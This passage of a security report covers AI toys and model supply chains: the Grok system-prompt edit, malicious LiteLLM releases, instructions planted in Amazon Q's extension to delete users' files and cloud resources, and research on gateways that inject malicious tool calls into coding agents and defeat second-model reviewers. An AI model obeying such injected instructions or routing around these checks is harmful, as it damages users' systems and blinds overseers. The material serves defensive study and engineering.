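Nine years later, two US senators accused the maker of the Miko robot of leaving files open in a similar way. In a letter of 11 February 2026 (Senator Blackburn's office, 2026), Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote that their staff had recorded a Miko 3's network traffic and found that anyone could download what appeared to be all of the toy's audio replies since December 2025, from thousands or possibly tens of thousands of conversations. Senator Blumenthal's office reports in *Blumenthal & Blackburn Demand Answers from Toy Maker for Exposing Sensitive Data* that the replies often included names and that Miko took the files down after receiving the letter. The files held only the robot's half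 of each conversation, but a reply usually reveals the question.

The senators accused Miko of letting strangers read the files, but did not suggest that strangers could replace them. Storage services set read and write permissions separately. If a toy fetches its speech as a stored file, anyone with write permission can choose the toy's words by swapping the file before the toy collects it. The senators also asked Miko for an unencrypted record of one real session, which would help show where the robot gets its audio. A builder can avoid the problem by letting only the speech program write to the storage, and by giving each toy a link that works only for its own files and expires after a minute or so.

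### One edit to Grok's instructions

A system prompt is the set of instructions that a company puts before every conversation. In May 2025, after somebody had edited the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa on the social network X. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that it did so even in answers to unrelated questions.

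xAI dated the edit to about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May. It called the edit an unauthorised modification that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against the company's policies. Newsday (2025), carrying an Associated Press story, attributes the change to an employee. Platformer noted that xAI did not say who it was. Neither describes an attack from outside.

The person responsible only had to edit the instructions. The unaltered model wrote every answer and the channel delivered each one unchanged, so a provider's digital signature would have been valid on all of them. Permission to edit the instructions therefore deserves as much protection as permission to write individual replies, and probably more, since an edit takes effect for everyone at once.

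xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, and said that somebody had circumvented it. The company announced two remedies that VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on each change. It would also add checks so that employees could no longer get round the review.

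The procedure had been circumvented before. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported in February that Grok had briefly withheld results containing claims that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had pushed through an unapproved prompt change. Three months later the company evidently still relied on people following the procedure.

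Publishing prompts also has limits, because the published record can be incomplete. In July 2025 Grok began posting antisemitic messages. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported that xAI blamed an update that introduced outdated code. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that the company removed a directive from the prompt. Willison, a programmer who follows these releases closely, found that some of the prompt text xAI blamed had never appeared in xAI's published prompt history. Staff were copying prompts to the public site by hand. He recommended publishing every prompt automatically when it goes live.

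Even so, outsiders could catch the gap only because xAI published its prompts. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* credited xAI with regularly releasing Grok's prompts and Anthropic with sharing Claude's, but gave OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta no credit for their leading systems.

A company can also make the review hard to skip, using the hashes described earlier. When reviewers approve a prompt, the review system adds the hash of that exact text to an approved list $L$. Before the backend uses a prompt $p$, it computes $H(p)$ and refuses to go on unless

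$$H(p)\in L.$$

If an employee edits the live prompt file without approval, its hash changes and the backend falls back to the last approved version. The employee could still defeat this by editing the list of approved hashes or the program that checks them, so both need the same protection as the prompt. For products like FoloToy's, which have separate instructions for each character, the backend needs to check every character's file.

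### A permission table for a talking toy

Suppose a small company makes a toy bear that talks with children and can also play voice messages from parents. The table lists four roles and the five most important actions. The filter service is a program that checks each reply before the bear speaks it.

| Action | Support agent | Engineer | Parent | Filter service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read transcript | One family's, for an hour, after the parent agrees in the app | Only in an emergency, and a second person must approve | Own child's | Only the reply it is checking and the few lines before it |
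| Edit profile | No; asks the parent to do it | No | Own child's, by choosing from fixed options | No |
| Edit instructions | No | Proposes a change; a second person must approve | No; chooses among approved characters | No |
| Send audio | No | No | Own toy, and the bear announces who is speaking | No; can block a reply or substitute an approved stock sentence |
| Push firmware | No; can ask one toy to install the current release | Proposes a release; a second person must approve | Can postpone an update for a few days | No |

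A support agent who can correct a misspelt name in a user's profile may also be able to change the assistant's instructions. Bondu's backend put the profile into the prompt, as many personalised assistants presumably do. If the profile has a free-text box for the parents' goals, anyone who can edit that box can write instructions to the model. Replacing the box with fixed options prevents this, but gives parents less flexibility. A name has to remain free text, but the backend can limit its length and characters.

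No member of staff can send audio to a child's toy. Only the parent's own app and the program that turns the model's replies into speech can do so. Companies that want staff to speak through a toy for demonstrations can build that feature into units they don't sell.

The filter service needs more care than its few permissions suggest, because it handles every reply. If it could rewrite text freely, an intruder who controlled it could make the bear say anything. If it can only pass a reply, block it or replace it with a stock sentence, the intruder can still silence the bear or make it repeat itself, which is annoying but fairly easy to notice. Any change to the filter's rules or stock sentences needs a second person's approval, like a change to the instructions. So does any change to the permission table, because an engineer could otherwise give themselves a new role.

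The person who approves a request has to be someone other than the person who made it. Rapid7 found that the backend of the hereO, a children's GPS watch, did not enforce this rule. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, an attacker could ask to join a random family's group and then accept the request on the family's behalf. The watch's maker said it fixed the fault within four hours, before it had shipped any watches.

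Some rough arithmetic shows what the limits gain. Suppose that each staff account has a 2% chance of falling to an intruder in a given year, a figure chosen only for illustration. If 20 people can change the instructions alone, the chance that at least one of their accounts falls is

$$1-0.98^{20}\approx 33\%.$$

If three employees can each make a change alone, and each has a 2% chance of having their account captured, an intruder has about a 6% chance of capturing at least one account. If a change needs approval from two of the three, the intruder has to capture two accounts, and the chance drops to about 0.12%. The 0.12% figure is optimistic because it assumes that each account is captured independently, and one convincing fake email can fool two colleagues.

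At Bondu, as at plenty of young companies, the whole team answered support questions. Even a company of six people can follow the table, because it assigns rights to roles, and one person can hold two roles through two separate accounts. An engineer on support duty uses an account that can't change anything, so someone who tricks the engineer during a support call gets access to only one family's transcripts for an hour.

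Waiting for a second person could also be dangerous when the bear is already saying something terrible. One person should therefore be able to switch the service off or return to an earlier approved version, since neither action lets anyone add new content. It would have been hard for Bondu to take down its console in ten minutes if doing so had required a meeting.

### Testing the controls

With the company's permission, an assessor can test for Bondu's fault by trying to log in to the staff console with an account that has no connection to the company. To check the profile interface for the Fisher-Price fault, the assessor sets up two parent accounts and checks whether either can see or change the child's profile on the other. A laboratory can test the stored audio by trying to download and replace a test file from outside the company. These tests take perhaps a day and use no real family's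 data.

Written answers about security are much weaker evidence than records and tests. In 2016, all the toymakers that Senate staff surveyed reported security measures, including access controls, firewalls and vulnerability testing, but three of the six products or companies under examination had recently had a breach or a serious flaw. An assessor can ask for a list of the accounts that can currently change the assistant's instructions, and for the record of the last change, showing who proposed and approved it. The assessor can then ask to watch an engineer attempt an unapproved change to a test copy.

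Finally, the assessor should send a message to the company's published security address and time how long it takes to reach someone with the authority to switch the console off. A message to CloudPets' support address bounced, and Joel had to look for Bondu's chief executive on LinkedIn.

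## Securing the update path

Approval by two colleagues protects a toy only if the toy's software can check that an incoming file is the one they approved. Without that check, anyone who controls the update server can replace the software in every toy at once. Even updates much smaller than new firmware, such as the song files Hasbro sent to the Furby, need this check. An assistant's character instructions, filter rules and model also need it, because anyone who can replace one of them can change what people hear.

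### From the source code to the toy

A build server downloads components that other people wrote and combines them with the programmers' source code to make the file that runs on the toy. The server should fetch exact versions of these components, start each release from a clean machine, and hold only the passwords that the current step needs. The maker can also make the build reproducible, so that the same source code always produces a bit-for-bit identical file. A second machine elsewhere can then repeat the build and compare the hashes, and an intruder would have to control both machines to tamper with the build undetected.

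The secret key that signs releases should be kept either in a hardware module that makes signatures but never gives out the key, or on a computer with no network connection. The hardware module stops an intruder from copying the key, but an intruder who can send it requests can still get a bad file signed. A person should therefore approve each signature after checking that the file's hash matches the second build's.

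Makers usually sign a short manifest that describes the firmware. Suppose the manifest $M$ names the device model $d_M$, the version $v_M$ and the hash $h_M$ of the firmware file. A bear of model $d$ running version $v$ downloads $M$, its signature $s$ and the file $f$. It should install $f$ only if

$$\mathrm{Verify}(pk,M,s)=1\ \wedge\ H(f)=h_M\ \wedge\ d_M=d\ \wedge\ v_M>v,$$

where $pk$ is the maker's public key, which the factory stored in the bear. Without the hash, an intruder could pair a genuine manifest with any file. Without the model, genuine software for a different toy would pass and might leave the bear dead. The version comparison blocks rollback, in which an attacker sends an old, genuine release that has a known flaw. (A signature from three years ago is still mathematically valid.) ETSI EN 303 645 also requires devices that update over a network to check who sent the update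 and whether anyone has altered it.

A laboratory can test these checks by sending a toy four files: a release with one byte changed, a release signed with a key that isn't the maker's, a genuine release for another model, and a genuine older release. The toy should refuse all of them. The chip should also repeat the signature check every time the toy starts, since someone who opens the toy can write to its memory directly.

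A careful maker then releases the update in stages. Suppose a faulty version crashes one toy in 200 and the maker sends it to 1,000 toys first. The chance of at least one crash is $1-0.995^{1000}$, or about 99.3%, so the maker will probably hear about the fault before the other toys get the update. Staged release works well against mistakes but less well against an intruder, whose software can behave normally until every toy has it.

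To recover from a failed update, the toy keeps its old software in one part of its memory while it tries the new software in another. If the new version fails to start or to reach the server, the toy goes back to the old one. The toy should raise its record of the lowest version it will accept only after the new version starts successfully, or a failed update could leave it with nothing it is allowed to run. Because the toy refuses old versions, the maker can't replace a bad version 12 by sending version 11 again and has to reissue version 11's contents as version 13.

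### The Update Framework

If the maker has only one signing key, anyone who steals it can take over every toy. Replacing the key doesn't help much, because the toys would accept any new key signed with the old one, and the thief can sign one too.

The Update Framework, usually shortened to TUF, is an open design that deals with this problem. It grew out of work by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers, the programs that install software on Linux computers. The Update Framework's specification assumes that an attacker may control the download server and may steal some of the keys. It divides the signing among four roles, each with its own keys:

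| Role | What it signs | Where its keys belong | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for every role, and how many of them must sign | Offline, with several people | The maker has no safe way to cancel a stolen key |
| Targets | The name, size and hash of each file that a device may install | Offline | An attacker can supply any file |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets list | Offline | An attacker can combine files that never belonged together |
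| Timestamp | The hash of the current snapshot, signed again at short intervals | Online, on an automatic system | An attacker can hide new updates |

The toy's update software checks the roles in a fixed order:

1. It starts from the root file that the factory installed and looks for newer ones, one version at a time. Enough keys from the old root file and enough keys from the new one must have signed each new file.
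2. It fetches the timestamp file and checks the signature, the version number and the expiry date.
3. It fetches the snapshot and checks that its hash matches the timestamp file, that the right keys signed it, that no version number in it has gone down, and that it hasn't expired.
4. It does the same for the targets file, this time comparing it with the snapshot.
5. It downloads the firmware, stops at the size that the targets file gives, and compares the hash.

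The snapshot matters when a product consists of several files. Suppose an intruder on the download server offers a toy bear the newest firmware with last year's filter rules. Both files have genuine signatures, but the snapshot lists the current versions of both, so the toy rejects the combination.

Expiry dates help the toy detect an attacker who keeps replying that there is no new update, which The Update Framework's *Security* page calls an indefinite freeze attack. The files the attacker sends are genuine but old. Because the timestamp file expires quickly, perhaps after a day, the toy's software can soon tell that something is wrong. It still can't get the update, and TUF leaves the maker to decide what happens next. A sensible design would keep the toy running its current software and warn the parents in the app, since families would soon stop using a bear that went silent whenever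 the Wi-Fi was down for a day.

Some people doubt that the regular re-signing is worth the trouble. *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, from Sigstore, a project that provides free signing tools, calls it "by far the most controversial part of TUF", since it addresses a fairly narrow threat. Re-signing the timestamp takes little effort because a machine does it. The other files expire too, so people periodically have to fetch offline keys from a safe to sign them. If they forget, every toy stops accepting updates until somebody signs. Toys can also outlast their makers. The firm behind Fisher-Price's bear went out of business, and under TUF nobody could have updated its toys afterwards without the root keys.

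An intruder who takes over the update server gets the timestamp key, since that key has to be online. With it they can withhold updates until the snapshot or another file expires, but they can't make a toy install anything the targets keys haven't signed. They could also raise the version numbers enormously, so that the maker's next genuine update looks like a rollback. TUF calls this a fast-forward attack. To allow recovery, a toy deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot files whenever the root file replaces the keys for those roles.

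### What a thief can do with one, two or three of five root keys

Suppose the bear's maker gives each of five people a root key on a small hardware token, and any three of them must sign.

A thief with one key can't do anything with it alone, even by signing three times, because a device must count only one signature from each key. When the company notices the theft, it issues a new root file that lists the four remaining keys and a replacement. Three of the four remaining holders can sign it, and their signatures satisfy both the old rule and the new one.

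A thief with two keys still needs one more to issue a new root file. The three remaining holders can replace both stolen keys, but now all three have to take part. If one of them has lost their token, neither the company nor the thief can issue a new root file.

With three keys, the thief can sign a root file that lists only the thief's own keys, and then sign any firmware. To deliver these files, the thief must also control the update server or the toy's connection. A toy that accepts the false root file will refuse the maker's genuine ones from then on, so the maker can't repair it remotely. The specification warns that safe recovery is nearly impossible.

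If the thief copied the three keys but left the tokens behind, the company can still sign too. Suppose the toys hold root version 7. Each toy will accept whichever version 8 reaches it first, the company's or the thief's. A toy that has received the company's version 8, which drops the stolen keys, will refuse the thief's, but a toy that has been offline all winter could still accept either one.

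With $n$ keys and a threshold of $t$, a thief needs $t$ keys to take over, and the company can no longer sign once it has lost $n-t+1$. With a three-of-five threshold, both numbers are three. A four-of-five threshold would make a takeover harder, but the company would be unable to sign after losing only two keys.

If each key had an independent 2% chance of theft in a year, the chance of losing three or more of the five would be about 1 in 13,000. Five tokens kept in the same office drawer give little more protection than one, because a single theft could take them all. The targets keys need a threshold as well, because a thief with enough of them can approve bad firmware without any root keys. In that case, the root holders can cancel the stolen keys with a single new file.

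A cheap toy may not have enough memory for four sets of files. For such devices, the SUIT (Software Updates for Internet of Things) working group at the IETF, the body that writes internet standards, designed a compact signed manifest. It contains the device type, a sequence number that must rise with each update, the firmware's hash and the installation steps. SUIT standardises what the device checks, but largely leaves the maker to guard and replace its keys.

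### The LiteLLM packages of March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets programs call a hundred or more language models through one interface. Developers install it about 15 to 20 million times a week from PyPI, the public Python package repository. On 24 March 2026, somebody uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 at 10:52 UTC.

FutureSearch, the company that first reported the attack to PyPI, gives its account in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). One of its engineers' machines crashed after a plugin for the Cursor code editor installed LiteLLM as one of its components. A bug in the malware caused the crash, so the discovery might have taken much longer if the attackers had been more careful. FutureSearch also noticed that LiteLLM's public code site had no release matching 1.82.8, which suggested that someone had bypassed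 the normal release process. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) came to the same conclusion.

The attackers got in through Trivy, a program that LiteLLM used to scan its own code for security problems. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), gives three causes. The build system fetched the newest version of Trivy, which had been compromised. All the build steps shared one environment. The passwords for publishing releases were stored permanently in that environment, where the scanner could read them.

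The malicious versions searched each machine for credentials, such as cloud access keys and database passwords, and sent them to an address that imitated LiteLLM's. None of the accounts from LiteLLM, PyPI or FutureSearch reports that the attackers altered a model's reply. They could have done so, because the code in 1.82.7 was inside the gateway's server program, which the replies pass through. Stolen credentials can also give attackers indirect access to the replies, for example through a toy maker's backend.

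Sources disagree about how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes and 47,000 downloads. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and over 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is the best to use because PyPI runs the package library and carried out the quarantine. LiteLLM's estimate is also hard to reconcile with its own advice that anyone who installed the package before 16:00 UTC that day should check their machine. There were presumably fewer victims than downloads, because automatic build systems fetch the same package repeatedly.

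Whether users were exposed depended on pinning, which means naming the exact version of a component to install. The bad versions of LiteLLM were downloaded 119,000 times in 2 hours and 32 minutes, or about 780 times a minute, compared with a usual rate of about 1,700. From this, PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of installations simply took the newest version. FutureSearch counted 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM, 88% of which would have allowed the bad versions. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the gateway and everything it needs, were unaffected because the image pinned its components.

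A lock file pins each package's version and records its hash, so the installer can detect if someone swaps the file behind an existing version number. PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore releases younger than, for example, three days. This works only if someone finds the malware during those days. In March, a user who hadn't waited found it. PyPI also works with researchers who scan new packages, so detection doesn't depend entirely on early victims. Cooldowns also delay security fixes unless the tool exempts them.

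LiteLLM paused its releases, changed its credentials and brought in Google's security firm Mandiant to help investigate. It then rebuilt its release system with separate environments. Starting with version 1.83.0-nightly, it also signed its Docker images, so an attacker with a stolen upload password could no longer produce an image that passed the signature check.

### A malicious release with a genuine signature

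On 21 October 2026 LiteLLM published another malicious version, 1.107.0. This time, LiteLLM said, its own release pipeline "built, signed and published" it. A customer who checked the signature on the Docker image would presumably have found nothing wrong.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a file that a staff member put in a public code repository on 27 May. The file contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. LiteLLM soon removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October an intruder used the key to enter the tool and found a token, a sort of password for programs, that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's entire GitHub account. The intruder used that token to obtain the tokens of two engineers.

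A release normally needed an engineer to start it and a special account, tied to a physical device in the office, to approve it. That week LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to publish fixes faster, so that a second engineer could approve a release instead. The intruder started the release as one engineer and approved it as another. This met the two-person requirement, but the intruder had gained access to both accounts through a single theft, a case that the 1 in 13,000 calculation leaves out.

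Keeping the physical device might not have been enough. Wang points out that the owner's token could have switched the rule off, and the intruder did use the token to disable another restriction. GitHub enforced these rules, and the owner could change GitHub's settings. Under TUF, the customer's machine enforces the threshold using keys the customer already holds, so a stolen owner's token can't lower the threshold.

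Offline keys would still fail if their holders signed whatever the build server produced. The intruder had redirected the release process to a different repository. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-2144* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities and malicious packages, the published source code for 1.107.0 did not contain the malicious files. A second build from that source would have produced a different hash, giving a signer who compared the two a reason not to sign. Scanning the finished package is less dependable. The same entry includes a report in which Amazon Inspector, an automatic scanner, found no harmful code in 1.107.0.

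The malicious version appeared at about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM noticed shortly before 13:00, and the package was frozen on PyPI by 13:23. The Docker images stayed up until 14:20 because the people with access to them were asleep. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the security firm Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads and that no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. A three-day cooldown would have avoided this release and the ones in March.

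The public accounts again describe stolen credentials and don't mention altered replies. But version 1.107.0 also fetched and ran new code from the attacker every hour, so the attacker could have added tampering later without publishing another version. LiteLLM has replaced its signing key, and since November it has used "keyless" signing, in which the pipeline gets a short-lived certificate for each release, so there is no long-term key to steal. Keyless signing wouldn't have stopped the October attack, because the pipeline itself signed the bad release.

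### Instructions hidden in an update to Amazon Q

Amazon Q Developer is an assistant that writes and runs code. In July 2025 an outsider used a GitHub token with too many permissions to tamper with the source code of its extension for Visual Studio Code, a code editor. The outsider added instructions for the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources, and Amazon's automatic process included them in the official version 1.84.0. According to Amazon's security bulletin, a syntax error kept the instructions from running and no customer's systems changed. Amazon cancelled the token, removed the instructions and published version 1.85.0.

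The outsider had planted instructions for the model, so this was prompt injection delivered through an update. Like the edit to Grok's instructions, it would have passed any check that only verified that the company had published the release. The review step failed, because a person should have had to read and approve the change before it could enter a release. The build system's token also should not have been able to change the source code.

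### Signing the model's own files

Companies that run their own copy of an open model download it as a set of large files. These files determine what the assistant says more directly than any other part of the software, yet for years most people downloaded them without checking a signature. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, working with Google, Nvidia and the security firm HiddenLayer, released the first stable version of a tool for signing them. The tool hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The verifier recomputes the hashes and checks for missing files.

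A valid signature proves that nobody has replaced the model on a download site or in the toy maker's storage since it was signed, as long as the verifier specifies whose signature it expects.

The signature doesn't show that the model behaves well. If someone tampered with the training data, the signer still signs the resulting model, much as LiteLLM's pipeline signed its malicious release. The signature also doesn't prove which model wrote a particular reply, because a server can check one set of files and then load another. Toy makers that rent a model from a company such as OpenAI never receive the files, so they can't check them.

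A maker that runs its own model should check the signature on the model files when it downloads them and again each time the server loads them, because an intruder may replace them in storage months later. It should also put the character instructions and filter rules in the same signed manifest.

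## Gateways between the application and the model

A toy maker can sign its firmware, filter rules and character instructions and still send every question through a gateway that someone else runs. The gateway's operator can then change what the toy says without stealing a key or forging an update.

### Why companies use gateways

Each model provider has its own accounts, prices and request format, so a company that uses three providers directly has to maintain three connections. Every program that calls a model also needs a copy of a provider key, a long password that determines who pays the bill. With a gateway, the company maintains one connection. The gateway stores the provider keys and issues each program or employee a separate key that works only on the gateway, so the company can cancel one key without affecting the others.

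Companies also use gateways to avoid depending on one provider and to spread their traffic, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*. Palmer (2026), in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*, also lists central logging and control over what each user may do as reasons. If one provider fails, the gateway can pass the request to another, so the user still gets an answer from the second-choice model. Some buyers use a gateway because the provider doesn't serve their country or charges more than they want to pay.

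Gateways are now common. By mid-2026, LiteLLM's prebuilt container image had been downloaded more than 240 million times, Fu and colleagues report, and the hosted gateway OpenRouter offered over 400 models from more than 60 providers.

### Why encryption doesn't prevent changes

To use a gateway, a developer replaces the provider's address in the application's settings with the gateway's. TLS then protects the connections on either side of the gateway, but not the reply while it is inside the gateway. Some companies use stricter forms of TLS, in which both sides present certificates or the application accepts only one particular certificate. These prove that the application has reached the right gateway, but not that the gateway passed on the reply unchanged.

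The model's reply is ordinary text in a fixed format, with separate labelled fields for the words, the name of a tool and the tool's settings. The application checks that the format is valid, so if a gateway changes what is in a field but leaves the labels alone, the altered reply passes the check. The gateway makes this change after the model has finished, so the provider's own logs would show the original reply.

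A request may also pass through several gateways, only one of which the application's owner has chosen. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, the client can't see the rest of the path, and honest gateways further along can't detect a change made by a dishonest one. For example, a developer might buy access from a reseller who buys it from a larger reseller, who uses OpenRouter.

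### What 428 gateways did

The best evidence on how often operators abuse their position comes from *Your Agent Is Mine*. Liu's team bought access to 28 gateways from the marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify stores, and collected 400 free ones from public online communities. Crosley (2026) describes the procedure in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*. The researchers opened an account on each gateway and connected a coding agent to it inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where malicious code can do little damage. The agent worked on programming tasks and ran every tool call it received, while the sandbox recorded changed files, new processes and unexpected network connections. The team counted a gateway as injecting malicious code only if it had replaced a command or software package with an attacker-controlled one.

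One paid gateway and eight free ones did this. Two of the free ones tried to hide it. One interfered only after the first 50 requests, and the other only when an agent was running without human approval on a Rust or Go project. A buyer who tests a new gateway with ten questions would probably miss this kind of tampering. The researchers may also have missed gateways with other triggers, so nine is a minimum.

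The team also sent Amazon cloud credentials through the gateways that would raise an alarm if anyone used them. After the credentials had passed through 17 of the free gateways, somebody used them. Another free gateway led to the theft of less than $50 from a planted cryptocurrency wallet. A gateway can read a password without changing the reply, so even a perfect check on replies would miss this kind of abuse.

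The sample covers the cheap end of the market. Most of the gateways came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones use one of two open-source templates. The team left out internal company gateways and invitation-only ones, and did not test LiteLLM or OpenRouter. The figures therefore don't measure how risky a large commercial gateway is for a company.

They also can't settle whether paying helps. One malicious gateway in 28 is 3.6%, and eight in 400 is 2.0%, but with a single case among the paid ones the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 18%. If a request passes through $k$ gateways and each is malicious with probability $p$, the chance of meeting at least one is

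$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

At the overall rate of 2.1%, the probability for a chain of four gateways is about 8%. This assumes that the gateways are independent. Resellers who buy from the same supplier aren't, so the real figure could be higher or lower for any particular chain.

Honest operators can end up in such a chain without knowing it. Liu's team deliberately leaked one of its own OpenAI keys in forums and chat groups that gateway operators use. Strangers used the key to generate 100 million tokens (word fragments), and the team could see the traffic of more than seven coding sessions. The team also set up poorly protected gateways as decoys. Other people's services began sending traffic through them, including 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex from 398 projects or computers. In 401 of these sessions (91%), the agent was running tool calls without asking anyone for approval. The programmers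 presumably didn't know that a research team could have rewritten their commands.

### Three defences on the user's own computer

The user can't see what the provider originally sent, but the user's computer can examine a tool call before running it. To see whether current agents do this, Liu's team first built a malicious gateway for research and sent 1,000 requests for each type of attack through each of four agents, including Codex and Claude Code. None of the agents checked whether the reply was genuine. Between 99.6% and 100% of the altered tool calls arrived in a form the agent would accept, although a permission prompt or a sandbox might still have stopped some of them.

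The team then tested an allowlist, a screening program and a log. An allowlist names the websites from which commands may download files and the software packages they may install, and the computer blocks everything else. The screening program has no list and scores each tool call on how suspicious it looks. The log only keeps a record. Crosley gives the results:

| Defence | Altered command | Package swapped for a lookalike | Attack hidden behind a trigger | Harmless commands affected |
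|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Screening | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |
| Log | Records only | Records only | Records only | None |

The allowlist's perfect score needs a good deal of qualification. The researchers generated both the attacks and the harmless commands with their own scripts. A simulated attacker who knew about the allowlist and used only approved sources got past it every time. Crosley also noticed that the paper describes the allowlist in two different ways, once as checking only websites and once as checking package names too. Only the second version can catch a lookalike package, which comes from the same approved website as the real one.

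Even a small rate of false alarms matters if attacks are rare. Suppose an agent runs 10,000 commands and a gateway has altered ten of them. An allowlist with a 1.0% error rate stops all ten if none uses an approved source, but it also stops about 100 harmless commands. The screening program flags about nine of the ten along with some 670 harmless ones, so roughly one warning in 75 is real. Most people would soon start ignoring the warnings. When the researchers adjusted the program to flag only 1% of harmless commands, it caught 43.5% of the altered commands and almost none of the lookalike packages.

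The allowlist also has to fail closed, meaning that the computer blocks a command whenever the check can't reach a decision. Crosley warns that in Claude Code, a check that crashes or times out does not stop the command, and that a typo in the settings can silently turn the check off. A builder should test the check with a forbidden command after every change to the settings.

The log doesn't prevent tampering, but it takes little storage. Each entry is about 1.26 kilobytes, so an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day adds about 1.3 megabytes daily. The log has to be kept on the user's side, where the gateway's operator can't edit it.

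### Four coding agents and 400 planted actions

*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* tested the whole sequence up to the action on the programmer's files. Fu and colleagues wrote 400 malicious tool calls, 100 each for running harmful code, introducing bugs, stealing private data and adding harmful software components. They inserted each call once into each of three tasks, all real bug reports from open-source projects, for 1,200 runs per setting.

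Coding agents rarely do the same thing twice, so a difference between two runs could be due to chance. To control for this, the team recorded a normal run and replayed the provider's replies, changing a single reply at a randomly chosen point. The gateway replaced the whole reply, added an action to it, added an action and reworded the explanation to match, or regenerated the reply so that no edit was visible.

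The agents blocked none of the planted actions, even in cautious modes such as Cursor's automatic review and Claude Code's planning mode. Planning mode is supposed to let the agent read files but not change them. The agent enforces this by instructing the model, so the instruction has no effect on a tool call that the gateway adds. A program, rather than a prompt, has to enforce a restriction like this.

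The team left out modes in which a person approves every action, since the results would depend on the person, so it is unknown how many of the planted actions a careful programmer would refuse. The quality of the agent's work would not help the programmer much in spotting them, since the share of tasks the agent completed fell by between 0.91 and 7.28 percentage points in a comparison of four models.

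The researchers then added two defences to Claude Code. One was an allowlist of websites and packages. The other was a second model that receives a short description of the task and the latest actions, then decides whether the next action should go ahead. The table shows the share of the 1,200 planted actions that each defence blocked.

| Defence | Whole reply replaced | Action added | Action added, text reworded | Reply regenerated |
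|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 34.9% | 44.1% | 31.1% | 30.8% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4% | 48.3% | 41.8% | 39.8% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.1% | 42.4% | 41.5% | 39.1% |
| Review by Kimi-2.7 Code | 49.9% | 40.3% | 42.8% | 44.4% |
| Review by Qwen3.6-Plus | 64.0% | 51.1% | 51.8% | 50.8% |

The allowlist did best when the gateway added an action to an otherwise unchanged reply. It blocked 529 of the 1,200 planted actions:

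$$\frac{529}{1200}\approx 44.1\%,\qquad 1200-529=671.$$

The other 671 ran. The allowlist also stopped 224 harmless actions, about one for every five runs. These were $224/(224+529)$, or 29.7%, of everything it stopped. This percentage isn't comparable with the 1.0% in the earlier experiment, which is the share of all harmless commands that the allowlist stopped. If each run contained ten harmless actions, for example, the comparable figure here would be a little under 2%.

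The share blocked was 100% in one paper and 31 to 44% in the other because the attacks differed. Liu's team tested the allowlist on altered downloads and installations, which are what an allowlist examines. A quarter of the tool calls that Fu and colleagues wrote introduce bugs, and a bug in the program's own code need not mention any website or package for an allowlist to check. The operator of a malicious gateway could find out which kinds of action get through and use only those, so 44.1% is not the chance of surviving an attack.

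Review by a second model covers more kinds of harm, but the results depend on the reviewer. When the gateway had reworded the explanation, Kimi-2.7 Code stopped 513 harmful actions and 582 harmless ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash stopped nearly as many harmful actions but only 74 harmless ones. The set-up did not send edits to existing files for review, so some planted actions never reached a reviewer. The collection contains 49 such edits, which accounted for 147 of the 1,200 runs, so a perfect reviewer could have blocked at most about 88% of the planted actions. A more capable model might do better than the four tested, particularly if it also saw the edits, but it would still have to judge whether an action looks reasonable without knowing whether the original model proposed it.

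### A reviewer behind the same gateway

Several agents already have a review function, but it made no difference in these tests because the review requests went through the same gateway as everything else. If the gateway adds a harmful action $c'$ to a reply, the agent asks the reviewing model whether $c'$ is safe. The gateway can replace $c'$ with something harmless before the question reaches the reviewing model, or change the answer from "no" to "yes" on the way back. In either case, the agent's owner sees that the action passed review.

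Using a reviewing model from a different company doesn't help if requests to it pass through the same gateway. In the tests with block rates of 39 to 64%, the agent contacted the reviewing model directly at its official address. A company that relies on those figures needs the same direct connection.

Price is probably why a company would connect directly to one model for reviews but not for everything. A reviewer reads a short summary and replies in a few words, so a company could pay the official price for reviews and use a cheaper gateway for most of its work. The gateway can still read everything else and make any changes the reviewer fails to catch.

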